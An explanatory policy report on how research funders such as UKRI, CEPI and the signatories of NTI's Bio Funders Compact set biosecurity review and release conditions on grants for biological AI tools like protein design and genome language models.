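# Biosecurity conditions on research grants for biological AI tools

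## Why would a research funder set biosecurity conditions on AI tools?

A grant condition is a requirement that an applicant or grantee must meet to receive or keep funding, whereas they can ignore guidance without losing funding. Some funders of life-science research now require scientists who build biological AI tools to submit to a biosecurity review, declare how someone could misuse the tool, or restrict who may use it. Biosecurity means measures against the theft, diversion or deliberate misuse of biological materials, knowledge and tools. Biosafety concerns accidents, such as a researcher's exposure to a virus or the virus's escape from a laboratory.

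Several organizations have moved toward biosecurity conditions on funding within a few years. In June 2024, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research internationally, launched the Bio Funders Compact. Funders that sign this public pledge commit to biosecurity reviews before and after funding. The US government issued its own policy in July 2026.

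### What the tools do, and why some of them cause worry

A biological AI tool is an AI system that is trained on biological data and produces predictions, insights or designs in biology. Carter and Wheeler use the name "AI biodesign tools" for much the same thing in *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*. The best-known example is AlphaFold, which predicts proteins' three-dimensional shapes. Google DeepMind used it to predict the structures of more than 200 million proteins in 2022 (GeekWire, 2024). Other tools propose new proteins for a particular job. Protein design has produced medicines, vaccines, enzymes and materials, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*, and AI has increased the number of laboratories that can design proteins.

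A third kind, the genome language model, learns patterns in DNA roughly as a chatbot learns patterns in text. Researchers have used such models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* reports that some of the designs worked when the team built them. Such viruses might one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

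Much of this research is in silico, meaning it is done entirely on computers. A team can build and release a powerful tool without handling any biological material.

A research funder might set such conditions because the same biological knowledge can be used to help or to harm. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of its models, told The Irish Times (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026) that the information behind a bioweapon also goes into an antidote or a vaccine. Research meant for benefit is called dual-use if someone could also use its results, methods or tools to cause harm. Much of biology fits that description to some slight degree, so funders usually focus on a small subset called "dual-use research of concern". Three British funders, the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council (BBSRC), the Medical Research Council (MRC) and the charity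 Wellcome, adopted the US government's definition of this subset in 2015. Their *position statement on dual use research of concern and research misuse* applies the term to work that can reasonably be expected to yield something others could directly misapply, with broad consequences for health, agriculture, the environment or security.

NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, whose signatories include several leading AI researchers and biologists, argues that AI could help unskilled people make a dangerous agent and could also make possible pathogens worse than those in nature. The signatories think such pathogens could become feasible within a few years without adequate safeguards. This is a judgement about the future, and other experts have rated the present danger lower. The US National Academies concluded in 2025 that existing tools could design toxins, whose harm would probably stay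 local, but were of limited use for modifying a pathogen. No tool could then design a new virus, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*. The bacteriophage work has made that last finding partly out of date, but only for viruses that infect bacteria. The developers of Evo 2, one of the models in that study, had excluded viruses of humans, animals and plants from its training data, and it did poorly when they tested it on proteins from human viruses.

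A design on a computer can cause harm only if someone turns it into physical genetic material, assembles it correctly and gets it to work. Synthesis screening applies at the first of these steps, when suppliers of DNA and RNA check their customers and the sequences they order. If screening caught everything, a funder could reasonably leave the software alone. But the NTI statement lists evasion of screening among the things AI might make easier, which is a reason to want another check before a design reaches a supplier.

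### Where in the life of a grant a funder can act

UKRI, the UK's national funding body, last updated its *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk* in June 2026. The policy covers nearly every stage that a university group seeking money to train a protein design model would go through.

When a funder first publishes a call for proposals, it can tell applicants what they must declare and what work it will not consider. It can then use the application form to ask for a risk statement, in which applicants explain how someone could misuse the work or tool and what the team will do about it. UKRI asks for this through its questions on ethics and responsible research, and it assures applicants that declaring a risk will not prejudice the decision. That assurance matters because applicants who expected to lose funding by being candid would write very little.

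The next step is pre-funding review, in which the funder checks a proposal's biosafety and biosecurity risks before deciding on the award. UKRI tells reviewers to consider whether the work is justified and whether the applicants have thought properly about risks and safer alternatives. Ultimately, reviewers must judge the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the team applies its proposed safeguards. The funder has the most power at this stage because it can still withhold the whole grant. Instead of refusing, UKRI may seek another expert opinion, require a formal risk assessment before work starts, or make the money contingent on approval by a local safety committee.

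Once the funder and the grant recipient sign an agreement, whatever the funder asked for becomes a term of the award. UKRI reserves the right to add conditions to a particular grant, including a right to follow up on risk management during the project. For an AI tool, the obvious condition to add is one on how the tool is released. Under managed access, the developer gives the tool or dataset only to users who meet stated criteria, with stricter criteria for riskier capabilities. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download and cannot control their use afterwards.

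The funder monitors the project while it is under way. UKRI requires grant holders to report significant changes, including any new or increased misuse risk. A funder concerned by a report can stop paying, and NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024) includes suspension and termination among its example clauses for funding agreements. A funder can also ask to review papers, data or code before publication, but by then it has usually spent most of the money and can withhold little except a last instalment or the next grant.

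UKRI requires applicants to identify misuse risks, but it only encourages their institutions to seek independent advice on managing them. It says it "may" impose the extra conditions, and the policy statement includes no figures on how often it has done so.

### The case for the funding stage, and a difficulty with it

NTI's argument in its *International Bio Funders Compact* is mostly that a check at the point of funding comes early, before an unduly risky project gets started. This argument is stronger for software than for most laboratory work. An institution can lock a freezer or close a laboratory after a project has started, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Before the award, the model doesn't exist yet, and the team can still easily change the training data or the release plan.

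The other reason is that grantees are bound by the conditions because they took the money, whatever their views on biosecurity. Funders who sign the Compact "acknowledge the leverage we have" over research practice.

A funder can first assess a project's risks at the application stage, but that is also when people know least about them. BBSRC, MRC and Wellcome conceded in 2015 that it "may be extremely difficult" to spot, at that stage, projects whose results others might misuse. A proposal for a protein design model describes what researchers intend to build, and the finished model may have capabilities that surprise even the people who trained it. The three funders therefore asked for risks to be assessed throughout the project, not only before the award, and to be told of any new ones.

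### A voluntary alternative: the 2024 commitments on protein design

Without conditions, a funder has to rely on researchers' promises, such as those made in the field of protein design. In October 2023, the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a summit on AI safety, explicitly modeled on the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (Carter, Curtis and colleagues, 2024), which came out of the summit, contains ten voluntary commitments.

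Some of the ten commitments are broad, such as doing research for the benefit of society. Others are specific enough to check. Signatories promise to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen to the industry standard, to report concerning research practices, and to keep evaluating their own software for safety and security risks. Suggested ways to do the last of these include fixing meaningful risks before release and limiting the release of tools whose risks they cannot fix. Openness remains the default, and the drafters warn against overstating risk as an excuse to limit open science.

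Scientists who actively develop AI for predicting or designing biomolecules may sign the commitment, and anyone may join a separate list of supporters. More than 100 scientists had signed by the launch in March 2024. *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024), in the newsletter of Rosetta Commons, a network of protein modelling laboratories, reports 154 signatories a week later. The list grew by 32 names over the next thirteen months, to 186 by April 24, 2025, which suggests that most of the people inclined to sign did so almost at once. The signatories include the Nobel laureates Frances Arnold and David Baker.

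The organisers told GeekWire that they did not intend to enforce the commitments, and each signatory decides how to carry them out. People sign as individuals, and the organisers say that no signature implies an employer's endorsement. Generate:Biomedicines' *Responsible Use of AI* (2026), for example, describes several senior people at the company as "individual signatories". Google DeepMind's researchers were absent from the early list. Two of them appear on the April 2025 list, but the company itself has still made no commitment under this text.

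The commitments do not apply to researchers who never sign them or to startups whose founders have never heard of them, so one developer can easily undo another's restraint. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University said in an interview relayed by Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026) that some developers have chosen to leave virology data out of their training sets, but that third parties could further train a model on the same data as long as it stays public. She and her co-authors had just warned in the journal *Science* that developers sometimes release new biological models without basic safety assessments.

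The drafters of the commitments seem to have seen a role for funders. Ian Haydon, who helped prepare the text, called implementation "the next and most important step" and expected to work on it with science funders. Rosetta Commons' *Biodesign in Focus* (2025) reported that CEPI was among the organisations that publicly backed the commitments. A January 2025 workshop that built on them addressed its advice to funding bodies as well as scientists, according to *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*. A funder can make such a voluntary commitment binding on a grantee by including it in the grant agreement.

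### The 2018 proposal and its models

The idea of common biosecurity rules for funders predates the concern about AI. At a meeting Wellcome hosted in London in June 2018, experts complained that nothing required grantees to consider minimum biosecurity standards. One case that concerned them was the reconstruction of horsepox, an extinct virus, from synthetic DNA. That October, Wellcome Trust and NTI's *Standards for Funders and Grantees to Identify and Mitigate Biological Risks* (2018) proposed a shared procedure. Researchers would assess biosecurity risks while designing their experiments and explain in the funding proposal how they would reduce them. There would then be an explicit decision on whether the expected benefits justified the remaining risk. The paper mentions AI only as an example of another field, where engineers had begun to write ethical standards for their own systems.

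The strictest of the three existing schemes that Wellcome and NTI offered as starting points came from iGEM, an international student competition in which teams engineer biological systems from standard parts. Every team had to file a safety form describing its risks and how it would manage them. A supervisor had to sign the final version, and a team that wanted to use an organism or part outside an approved list had to wait for permission. According to iGEM's *Safety Forms* (2018), teams had to comply in order to compete and could be disqualified immediately if they did not. Even so, many teams did not know the rules or did not follow them. *iGEM and Gene Drives* describes how the organisers responded with several overlapping ways of catching work that teams had not declared. The mandatory form therefore left gaps despite the penalty, even though the contest was much smaller and easier to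 monitor than a national research system.

The second model was the 2015 statement by BBSRC, MRC and Wellcome, which built on steps they had agreed ten years earlier. *Managing risks of research misuse associated with grant funding activities* (Carr, 2006) reports that in September 2005 the three funders, which together spent about £1.2 billion a year, agreed to add a question about misuse to their application forms and to mention misuse in their instructions to referees. By 2015 they had also said they would refuse an application if nobody could resolve its serious risk of misuse, though they expected such refusals to be extremely rare. They listed new tools with generic applications among the areas that might need careful review, which reads today like an early description of the AI problem. Otherwise they relied on scientists to govern themselves.

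The last model came from sponsors of gene-drive research. A gene drive makes a chosen gene spread through a wild population, such as malaria mosquitoes, faster than ordinary inheritance would. *Principles for gene drive research* (Emerson, James and colleagues, 2017) set out five principles on matters such as safety, transparency and public engagement, which 13 organisations had endorsed at publication. Here the funders made the pledge, much as they do in the Compact. *Taking stock*, a review by Roberts, Hackett and colleagues (2024), later found high levels of alignment with the principles but called them "soft policy". Three of the four people who wrote the principles were among the reviewers. Claudia Emerson, the lead author in 2017, later helped draft the protein design commitments.

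NTI then extended the proposal to publishers and planned a working group for 2019. According to the original paper, a pilot with one or more funders would run in 2020 and 2021. The Compact followed in 2024, and by then the argument included AI.

Grant conditions bind only the people who take the money. A startup funded by venture capital may never face one, and neither may a university group whose funder asks about misuse only when somebody plans to handle a pathogen. It is therefore unclear whether conditions reach the developers whom guidance misses, or mostly those who would have signed a pledge anyway.

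## What does the Bio Funders Compact ask of funders, and does it cover AI?

The Bio Funders Compact binds only the funders that sign it. Scientists who apply for grants have no duties under the Compact until a signatory puts the pledge into an application form or a grant agreement. The Compact covers AI only marginally. One of the optional examples under the pledge mentions research done entirely on computers, but NTI's later guidance for funders reviewing proposals excludes such research for now.

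### The five commitments

In NTI's text of the Compact, each signatory commits to:

1. review biosecurity and biosafety before funding, as part of its decisions on proposals;
2. assess after funding whether its researchers follow best practices in biosecurity and biosafety;
3. develop an implementation plan that suits its own mission and needs;
4. name a person or team to oversee the reviews and other work under the pledge;
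5. share best practices for assessing and reducing risk with other funders.

The Bio Funders Compact mentions AI only in its preamble, as something that speeds up biotechnology. Its commitments leave most of the detail to each signatory. A funder must review proposals, but the compact sets no standard for the review, no level of risk at which the funder must reject a proposal, and no deadline. The funder must write an implementation plan but need not publish it, and it faces no penalty if it does nothing. One funder could add a single question about misuse to its application form while another sent every risky proposal to outside experts, and both could claim to have kept the first commitment.

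### What the Compact offers only as examples

The Bio Funders Compact follows its commitments with a longer list of "examples of steps that our organizations can take". This list contains nearly all the specific measures, including the inspections and the power to stop funding, so readers can easily mistake it for part of the pledge. Signatories must hold reviews of some kind, but they can choose which of these steps to adopt.

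The first example describes a pre-funding review for proposals that involve or could generate highly transmissible and virulent biological agents. Qualified staff would check each proposal for dual-use research of concern and for information hazards, meaning knowledge that could help someone cause harm if it spread. The review would cover in silico proposals "with potentially harmful applications when transitioning from digital designs to physical biological systems". This is the only place where the Compact deals with computational work. A model that proposes changes to the surface protein of a pandemic virus would probably qualify, because a laboratory could build the designs. A general protein design model is a harder case. Someone could misuse it, but its developers may have no pathogen in mind, and a funder could reasonably conclude that the project won't generate a dangerous agent.

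Reviewers would assess the project's risks and proposed safeguards, and compare it with safer ways of answering the same question and with not funding it at all. A funder can make such comparisons for software, for instance by asking whether a model would still be useful without viral sequences in its training data. Two further checks cover the team's training in biosecurity and biosafety and its laboratory's ability to handle biological materials safely. The laboratory check is irrelevant to a group whose only equipment is a computing cluster. The list has no questions about training data, intended users or open weights, which a reviewer of an AI proposal would most need to ask about.

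The next set of examples concerns funding agreements. A funder could require grantees to:

- follow the biosafety and biosecurity protocols that apply where they work;
- report accidents and near misses involving biological materials;
- report changes to the research plan that may create new risks;
- accept a review of the data and publications they make public.

The funder could also reserve the right to suspend or end funding after a "major" violation.

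For an AI developer, the most useful of these clauses is probably the one on changed plans. A team that decided halfway through to train its model further on viral data would have to tell the funder. The clause on publications mentions data but not code or model weights, so a funder that copied it word for word might not be able to examine the model itself before release. The right to end funding also depends on there being a rule to break. Laboratories have detailed biosafety manuals, but developers of biological AI tools had almost nothing comparable in June 2026, a month before the new US policy. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026), written that month at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, found no legally binding requirements or standardized frameworks for reducing the misuse risks of such models in universities or companies. To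 be able to end an AI grant, a funder would therefore have to write the rule itself, for example by making a particular release plan a term of the award.

To monitor grantees, a funder could inspect laboratories, audit operating procedures, check risk assessments and training documents, or periodically review research plans for new risks. An inspector would learn little from visiting a modelling group's premises. Reviewing research plans would work for a model, as long as the funder did it before the team released the weights.

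Funders could also set aside part of a grant for safety measures. This matters for AI because Hanke and colleagues say that evaluations and safeguards take substantial resources, which makes them less feasible for many developers of biological AI models, who tend to be academics. In another of the examples, funders share records of research they chose not to fund. This would make it harder for a group turned down on biosecurity grounds to take the same proposal to another funder.

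### Three signatories after two years

CEPI announced the launch of the Compact on June 20, 2024, in *International Bio Funders Compact to Integrate Biosecurity into Life Science Research Funding*. According to CEPI, many funders did not rigorously review biosecurity when making decisions and had no agreed best practices for doing so, a gap that the Compact should fill. CEPI referred to funders and investors in government, philanthropy and the private sector.

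The founding signatories were CEPI, the Global Health Security Fund and Sentinel Bio, which was then a new philanthropic fund that had not yet opened. On August 3, 2026, NTI's page still listed only these three. No government agency had joined, and neither had any of the large foundations that pay for much of basic biology. NTI nevertheless described the Compact in 2026 as a "growing coalition" on its *Risky Business* blog.

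The three signatories also have unusually close ties to biosecurity work. CEPI launched the Compact together with NTI. Sentinel Bio exists to eliminate pandemic risks, and it reported in GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a July newsletter, that it supports NTI's work on AI and biosecurity policy. These funders would probably have taken an interest in biosecurity without a pledge, so their signatures tell us little about whether the Compact can persuade a funder with other priorities.

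It is also hard to find out what the signatories have done under the Compact. NTI intended them to report their progress at regular meetings of the Bio Funders Forum. NTI's project page lists no progress reports, no implementation plans from individual signatories and no figures on how many proposals they have reviewed, changed or refused. The closest thing to a public plan is CEPI's Biosecurity Strategy, which participants discussed at the first Forum as one way to carry out the commitments.

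### What the funders said about AI

The first Forum took place on October 29, 2024. According to NTI, the three signatories met representatives of several organisations that had not signed:

- the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder of biomedical research
- the Kavli Foundation
- Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving
- CARB-X, which funds the development of new antibiotics and other measures against resistant bacteria
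- PhRMA, the trade association of the US drug industry

Participants cited AI biodesign tools as one of several fast-moving areas where they found risks hard to assess. The most concrete idea NTI reported was to write DNA synthesis screening requirements into future grant agreements, and participants discussed options for doing so. Such a clause would affect AI-generated designs when someone orders them, but the developer could still release the model to anyone.

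The funders held their second meeting online on May 9, 2025, just after a US executive order had raised the question of oversight for research without federal funding. NTI's *Biological Research Funders Prioritize Stronger Biosecurity and Biosafety Practices* reports that the group discussed how its members were approaching the risks of AI biodesign tools. They recognized that the tools could speed up discovery, and stressed the need for equitable access and responsible use. NTI reported no decision on AI, such as a shared question for application forms or a common rule on releasing models. The funders spent much of the meeting on ways to weigh a proposal's risks against its benefits, and NTI previewed a tool to help them do so.

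In August 2026, NTI's page listed no later Forum, although NTI was still recommending the Forum to funders that year. The meetings are private, which may let funders speak more frankly about proposals that worried them, but it also leaves NTI's own short summaries as the only public record.

NTI's staff connected the Compact with AI more directly in April 2025, when they presented it to scientists and publishers at a workshop on how to publish computational models of biological agents. Their slides, in the National Academies' *Responsible Development & Dissemination of AIxBio Models* (2025), describe the Compact as asking funders "to consider biosecurity" and add that the way a model is released is a key part of that. The Compact's text does not mention releasing models, so this was an interpretation by NTI, which convened the Compact, and a signatory could ignore it without breaking its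 pledge.

Later in 2025, NTI's *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks* formally recommended that life science funders in government and the private sector encourage responsible development of biological AI models by considering biosafety and biosecurity in their funding decisions and "by working with the Bio Funders Compact". It also called on public and private funders to pay for research on guardrails for the tools. These recommendations accompanied a statement on AI and biosecurity risks signed by more than 35 experts. At the time, NTI did not offer funders a way to review AI proposals.

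### How NTI's guidance works

NTI published the tool it had previewed at the second Forum as *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity & Biosafety Risks*, in a PDF dated January 2026. Six outside experts contributed, including CEPI's director of biosecurity, and Coefficient Giving paid for the work. The guidance is voluntary, so a funder can belong to the Compact and never use it. NTI also notes that publication does not mean every signatory formally endorses it.

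A funder applies the guidance only after it has judged proposals on scientific merit and drawn up a shortlist, so it doesn't have to assess the misuse risk of projects it would not have funded anyway. The review then has up to three steps.

**Rapid screening** begins with a question about whether the research is entirely in silico. If the project includes laboratory work, the funder goes on to ask whether it involves any of the following:

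- a pathogen known to be capable of causing an epidemic or pandemic
- changes to a biological agent that would make it more able to cause large-scale harm
- an agent whose ability to spread or cause severe disease is unknown

If none applies, the funder carries out its ordinary safety and ethics checks, and the guidance requires no further review. If even one applies, the proposal moves to the next step.

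**Detailed assessment** is where the funder decides whether the project is worth its risks. Research with agents that could cause widespread harm should go ahead only if it meets four core requirements:

1. The researchers will work safely, securely and responsibly.
2. They have taken measures to minimize the residual risk.
3. They can give adequate assurances of substantial public health benefits in the near term, with a plausible plan for sharing those benefits fairly around the world.
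4. No safer research could achieve the same public health ends.

The third and fourth requirements are hard to meet. Even a good basic science project may have no near-term health benefit, and a team would struggle to prove that no safer alternative exists.

The funder judges how bad the harm could be by going through ten possible effects of the research, including making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it evade diagnostic tests or treatments, and recreating an extinct agent. It judges how likely the harm is from factors such as infectious aerosols, large volumes of a pathogen, the laboratory's safety classification and the institution's track record. It then compares the project with other ways of spending the same money. NTI's example is a team that wants to make a virus more transmissible but might learn as much by studying mutations that weaken it, or by comparing existing strains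 on a computer. Computational work is presented in this part of the guidance as a safer substitute for a dangerous experiment.

**Risk mitigation** applies to proposals that the funder still wants to support. The funder checks that the facilities meet international biosafety standards and that a qualified biosafety officer has approved the proposal. It asks for a biosecurity plan and helps the grantee write one if none exists. A table lists nine areas for the plan, with measures such as background checks on staff, locks and alarms, and buying DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. The grantee should also have a procedure for handling sensitive results before publication.

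Much of this step lists measures for funders to "consider", such as paying for better safety at an under-resourced laboratory. Two recommendations are firmer. Work should not proceed if nobody can mitigate a critical risk, and funders should require researchers who lack a plan for pausing work and notifying the funder after an unexpected, high-consequence finding to make one before they start. These are still recommendations to the funder, and they become requirements for a grantee only when the funder adopts them.

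### A protein model at the first question

Suppose a university group applies to a foundation for a grant to train a protein model that predicts how mutations in a respiratory virus change its ability to attach to human cells. These predictions could help vaccine designers anticipate new variants. The group will use published data and rented computing time, and will do no laboratory work.

The foundation likes the science and starts the rapid screening. The project is entirely in silico, so the answer to the first question is yes and the screening ends there. NTI says its guidance for such work "is still under development" and refers the funder to "existing organizational or external guidelines". The foundation never reaches the question about pandemic pathogens, although the project concerns one. It also skips the search for a safer alternative and the requirement for a plan to pause work.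 Such a plan would suit this project, because the model might turn out more capable than expected.

If the group also made some of the predicted proteins in a laboratory and measured how well they attached, the project would no longer be entirely in silico. But the guidance's conditions of use also exclude AI-enabled biological design, synthesis or optimization that could lead to physical outputs such as synthesized sequences. If the group used its model to choose which proteins to make, the proposal would therefore still fall outside the guidance. NTI describes a separate framework for this kind of work as "forthcoming".

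Together, the two exclusions leave out the example singled out in the Compact, in which a computer design with harmful applications is turned into something physical. A signatory that wants to follow that example has to devise its own review.

The foundation's next step depends on what guidelines or tools it already has. CEPI can use the risk tool for AI projects that it published in February 2026, under which it may require an outside expert evaluation or restrictions on access (CEPI, 2026). A small foundation with no biosecurity staff may have no guidelines at all. It could borrow the Global Risk Index, a set of scoring rubrics for biological AI tools from RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The index's developers recommend that funders use it before paying for a tool. However, Hanke and colleagues point out that the rubrics are for assessing finished tools,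 and that nobody has yet explored how well they work on proposed models.

NTI's blog post introducing the guidance makes funders more likely to screen AI proposals incorrectly. It says readers "don't need to be a biosecurity expert" to use the guidance, and its summary of the rapid screening omits the question about in silico work. A funder that relied on the post would ask only about dangerous pathogens, risky modifications and unknown agents. It would answer no for a general protein design model and treat the proposal as low-risk, even though the proposal would need a separate review under the full guidance.

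### The missing framework for AI

NTI had not published the separate framework by early September 2026. On September 7, the web version of NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks* still described the work as under development and the framework as forthcoming. NTI did publish *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* in January 2026. It includes some recommendations to funders, but it covers who may use a tool rather than how to decide whether to fund one.

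The existing questions are poorly suited to reviewing AI proposals because aerosols, laboratory classifications and volumes of virus have no counterpart in a software project. Hanke and colleagues consider laboratory frameworks inappropriate for biological AI models because both the risks and the ways of reducing them differ. Jassi Pannu, one of those five researchers, also contributed to NTI's guidance. The list of ten harmful effects would be easier to adapt, since a funder could ask whether a model is likely to help someone cause them. Pannu and other researchers had already derived a list of worrying AI capabilities from a similar list in the 2024 US policy on dual-use research.

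The Johns Hopkins team's own proposal gives some idea of how a review for AI could work. A model would need review if its developers could reasonably expect it to have a capability of concern, such as predicting how a virus could escape immunity, or if they planned to train it on sensitive data. The team identifies sensitive data using Biosecurity Data Levels, a scheme that sorts datasets into five tiers, from 0 to 4, by how much they could contribute to dangerous AI capabilities. Data from any tier above 0 would trigger a review. Reviewers would assess the risks and benefits separately, then combine the two assessments and recommend proportionate safeguards.

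This partly answers the worry that funders know too little about a project at the application stage. Many biological models have a specific purpose, which applicants must state to get funding. Hanke and colleagues give the example of EVEScape, a model built to predict viral mutations that evade the immune system. A reviewer could have recognized its dual-use potential from a description of that goal. The foundation's hypothetical applicants would meet the first trigger for the same reason.

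The approach works less well for foundation models, which are broad models that other people adapt to many tasks. Their developers may have no particular capability in mind, and Hanke and colleagues accept that concerning capabilities would be less apparent. The data trigger helps because a team usually knows what data it will train on, and reporting that takes less judgement than forecasting what the model will be able to do. But the trigger would not detect a model that became dangerous only after someone else trained it further on viral data.

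Hanke and colleagues expect only a small fraction of models to need a full review. They want the process to be voluntary at first and, if it proves effective and feasible, to become mandatory for models that could pose pandemic-level risks. It is still an outline with no scoring system, and they call for developers and reviewers to test it on real projects.

### Is the pledge too loose and too small?

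The obvious criticism of the Compact is that few funders have signed it and it commits them to little. A signatory can keep its promise with a weak review, and outsiders can't easily tell, because signatories don't have to publish their plans or results. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology*, a May 2026 paper, calls for a firmer approach in which funders make grants conditional on biosecurity-by-design, meaning that researchers build safeguards into a project from the outset. Funders would also treat the cost of those safeguards as an essential part of the budget.

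NTI replies that the Compact has to be flexible to suit a "diverse set of funding institutions". This is reasonable, because CEPI pays for vaccine development, which can involve dangerous pathogens, while Sentinel Bio supports policy research and software for screening DNA orders. A single mandatory checklist would be a poor fit for at least one of them. NTI also hopes to involve venture capital investors, who have no peer review panels, decide differently from a research council, and would be unlikely to sign a document written for university grants. In ImpactAlpha's *With oversight lagging, biotech VCs must lead on safety*, two NTI staff members urged these investors to use the Compact and the Forum, partly because many biotech startups have few compliance systems.

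However, a flexible pledge is meant to bring in more funders, and so far this one hasn't. The list had the same three names after two years, even though signing requires very little of a funder. A stricter pledge might have attracted even fewer. Organisations such as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute may also have learned something at the Forum and changed their reviews without signing, although NTI's accounts of the meetings give no example of this. *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, a review article from February 2025, credits the Compact with promoting accountability and transparency by encouraging funders to commit publicly. That is true of the signatures, but the claim would be stronger if the signatories also published what their reviews had found.

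The Compact doesn't prescribe a method, which has had one clear advantage for AI, because CEPI could introduce its own rules for AI projects while NTI's framework was still unfinished. But the Compact didn't require CEPI to do so, and the other two signatories could wait for NTI or leave AI out of their reviews altogether without breaking any of the five commitments.

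## What must an applicant to CEPI declare and accept?

Applicants who want to build an AI tool with CEPI's money must assess how someone could misuse the tool and describe their safeguards. They must also accept that CEPI may ask for an outside evaluation or limit who can use the finished tool. CEPI appears to have published more detailed conditions on AI than any other funder of life-science research, including a form on which applicants score the risks themselves. The form has no rule for turning those scores into an overall rating, and there appears to be no public account of anyone using the form.

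The conditions come from two documents. CEPI's first Biosecurity Policy, which it approved in December 2025 and published in February 2026, covers every kind of biological research. CEPI's *AI tool risk identification* (2026), dated February 2, is the form for AI projects.

### The parts of the policy that matter for AI

Shallcross and Hebbeler, who work on biosecurity at CEPI, introduce the policy in *Strengthening biosecurity and biosafety oversight* as a way of supporting the Bio Funders Compact. They list nine areas in which CEPI has "expectations" of the organisations it funds. The compliance form that CEPI (2026) issued in April lists the same nine as "requirements". For each one, a partner gives evidence and states that it complies fully, that it complies partially, or that the requirement does not apply. A partner that complies only partially can use the form to ask CEPI to pay for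 improvements.

Five of the requirements cover how a project is run in general: obeying the law, assessing risks, managing the work, storing samples and planning for emergencies. The other four concern AI.

CEPI's partners must protect data that could help someone cause harm, and the policy extends this duty to AI tools derived from such data. A model can retain much of what it learned in training, so a team would gain little by locking up a dataset and then publishing a model trained on it. The compliance form is less demanding than the policy here, since a partner only has to list the information security standards it applies to the work.

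The policy also bars work that could produce what CEPI calls a "virus with enhanced epidemic or pandemic potential", or VEEPP. Partners must send CEPI a full description of any work that may generate a VEEPP so that it can assess the risks, and applicants with AI projects must give an "appropriate justification" if their laboratory work is likely to generate one. CEPI seems to have kept some discretion to allow such work, since it would have no reason to ask for a justification if it always refused.

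Under the requirement on synthesis, partners must buy synthetic DNA and RNA responsibly. They sign a statement that they use a suitable supplier, and they tell CEPI if none is available. Shallcross and Hebbeler add that the requirement covers synthesis equipment as well as services, which matters because a laboratory with its own synthesizer doesn't need to send its designs to a supplier. For an AI project, the requirement applies only once the team wants to make something its model has designed.

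Only the last of the four, on new technologies, deals with AI directly. CEPI expects its partners to comply with the 2024 community commitments on AI for protein design. Scientists sign these commitments voluntarily, but a company that CEPI funds must follow them even if none of its staff signed.

Some of the commitments are easy for CEPI to check. The promise to buy DNA from suppliers that screen their orders repeats the policy's own requirement, and CEPI can ask to see evidence that a team has evaluated its software for risks. A promise to do research for the benefit of society would be much harder to check. The compliance form doesn't mention the commitments. Under this requirement, it only tells partners to complete the AI form if they are using or developing AI tools "to predict or modify viral sequences".

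### When does the policy cover a purely computational project?

The policy applies to those who handle "biological materials", which CEPI defines to include genetic sequence data. A team that downloads viral genomes to train a model is therefore handling biological materials, even if it never works with physical samples.

CEPI's FAQ makes this less clear. CEPI exempts projects that involve no biological materials from its general policy, but announces a separate assessment for AI. If sequence data always count as biological materials, the exemption covers very few developers of biological AI tools, because most of their models learn from sequences. The exemption would make more sense if CEPI meant only physical materials. A purely computational project would then face only the AI assessment.

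It is also unclear which projects need the AI assessment. CEPI designed the form for projects that "include development of AI tools", and its list of tools is broad:

- large language models, which work with ordinary text
- biological AI tools
- software that connects a language model to a biological AI tool
- agentic systems, which can carry out a series of steps on their own, using any of these capabilities

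The instruction in the compliance form is narrower because it mentions only viral sequences, but broader because it covers teams that use an AI tool as well as those that develop one.

These differences hardly matter for a team training a model on viral sequences to design vaccines. The team handles sequence data and is developing a biological AI tool that predicts or modifies viral sequences, so it must complete the AI form even if it does no laboratory work.

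Other projects are harder to classify. A general protein design model trained without viral data is a biological AI tool, but the instruction in the compliance form doesn't apply to it. A vaccine laboratory that uses another company's model to choose mutations must complete the AI form under that instruction. However, many of the questions are for developers, and the laboratory may not know how the company filtered its training data. A chatbot that summarises clinical trial reports uses no sequence data, but language models are on CEPI's list.

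CEPI could settle most of these cases with one sentence saying that the AI form is due whenever a project develops an AI tool or uses one on viral sequences. Until it does, applicants would be wise to assume that the form is due in both cases. CEPI already tells them that they "must provide an assessment of risks" for any AI tool it funds.

### Describing the tool

The first part of the AI form is a table where applicants name the grantee, the project and the software developer, and give the tool's type, name and version. The version matters because developers often update a model during a grant, and CEPI's approval of one version might not be appropriate for the next.

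Applicants must state the tool's expected use on a computer, such as designing an immunogen, the part of a vaccine that provokes the immune response. They must also state what the results will be used for, from early laboratory tests to manufacturing and clinical trials.

Applicants then answer yes or no to whether the project has any laboratory or animal component, and whether that laboratory or animal work is likely to generate a VEEPP. If there is such a component, they also state how they will reduce the risks. The second question is about what happens in the laboratory, so an applicant with a purely computational project can truthfully answer no, even if someone else could later use the model's designs in an experiment. CEPI has to rely on the scored questions to find that risk.

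### The scored questions

The form has four scored questions. Applicants must explain each score and describe any safeguard that already exists or that they propose to add.

**Use by experts.** Applicants rate whether an experienced scientist could use the tool to cause harm more efficiently, quickly or easily than with existing tools or techniques. The scale runs from 1 (no change in the likelihood of harm) to 4 (a significant increase).

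Comparing a model with existing tools is sensible, since refusing to fund a copy of something already freely available would not make anyone much safer. But the same model could score lower each year as the public alternatives improve. CEPI also doesn't specify which existing tools to use as the baseline, so two applicants with similar models would get different scores if one compared its model with the best software in the field and the other with ordinary laboratory methods.

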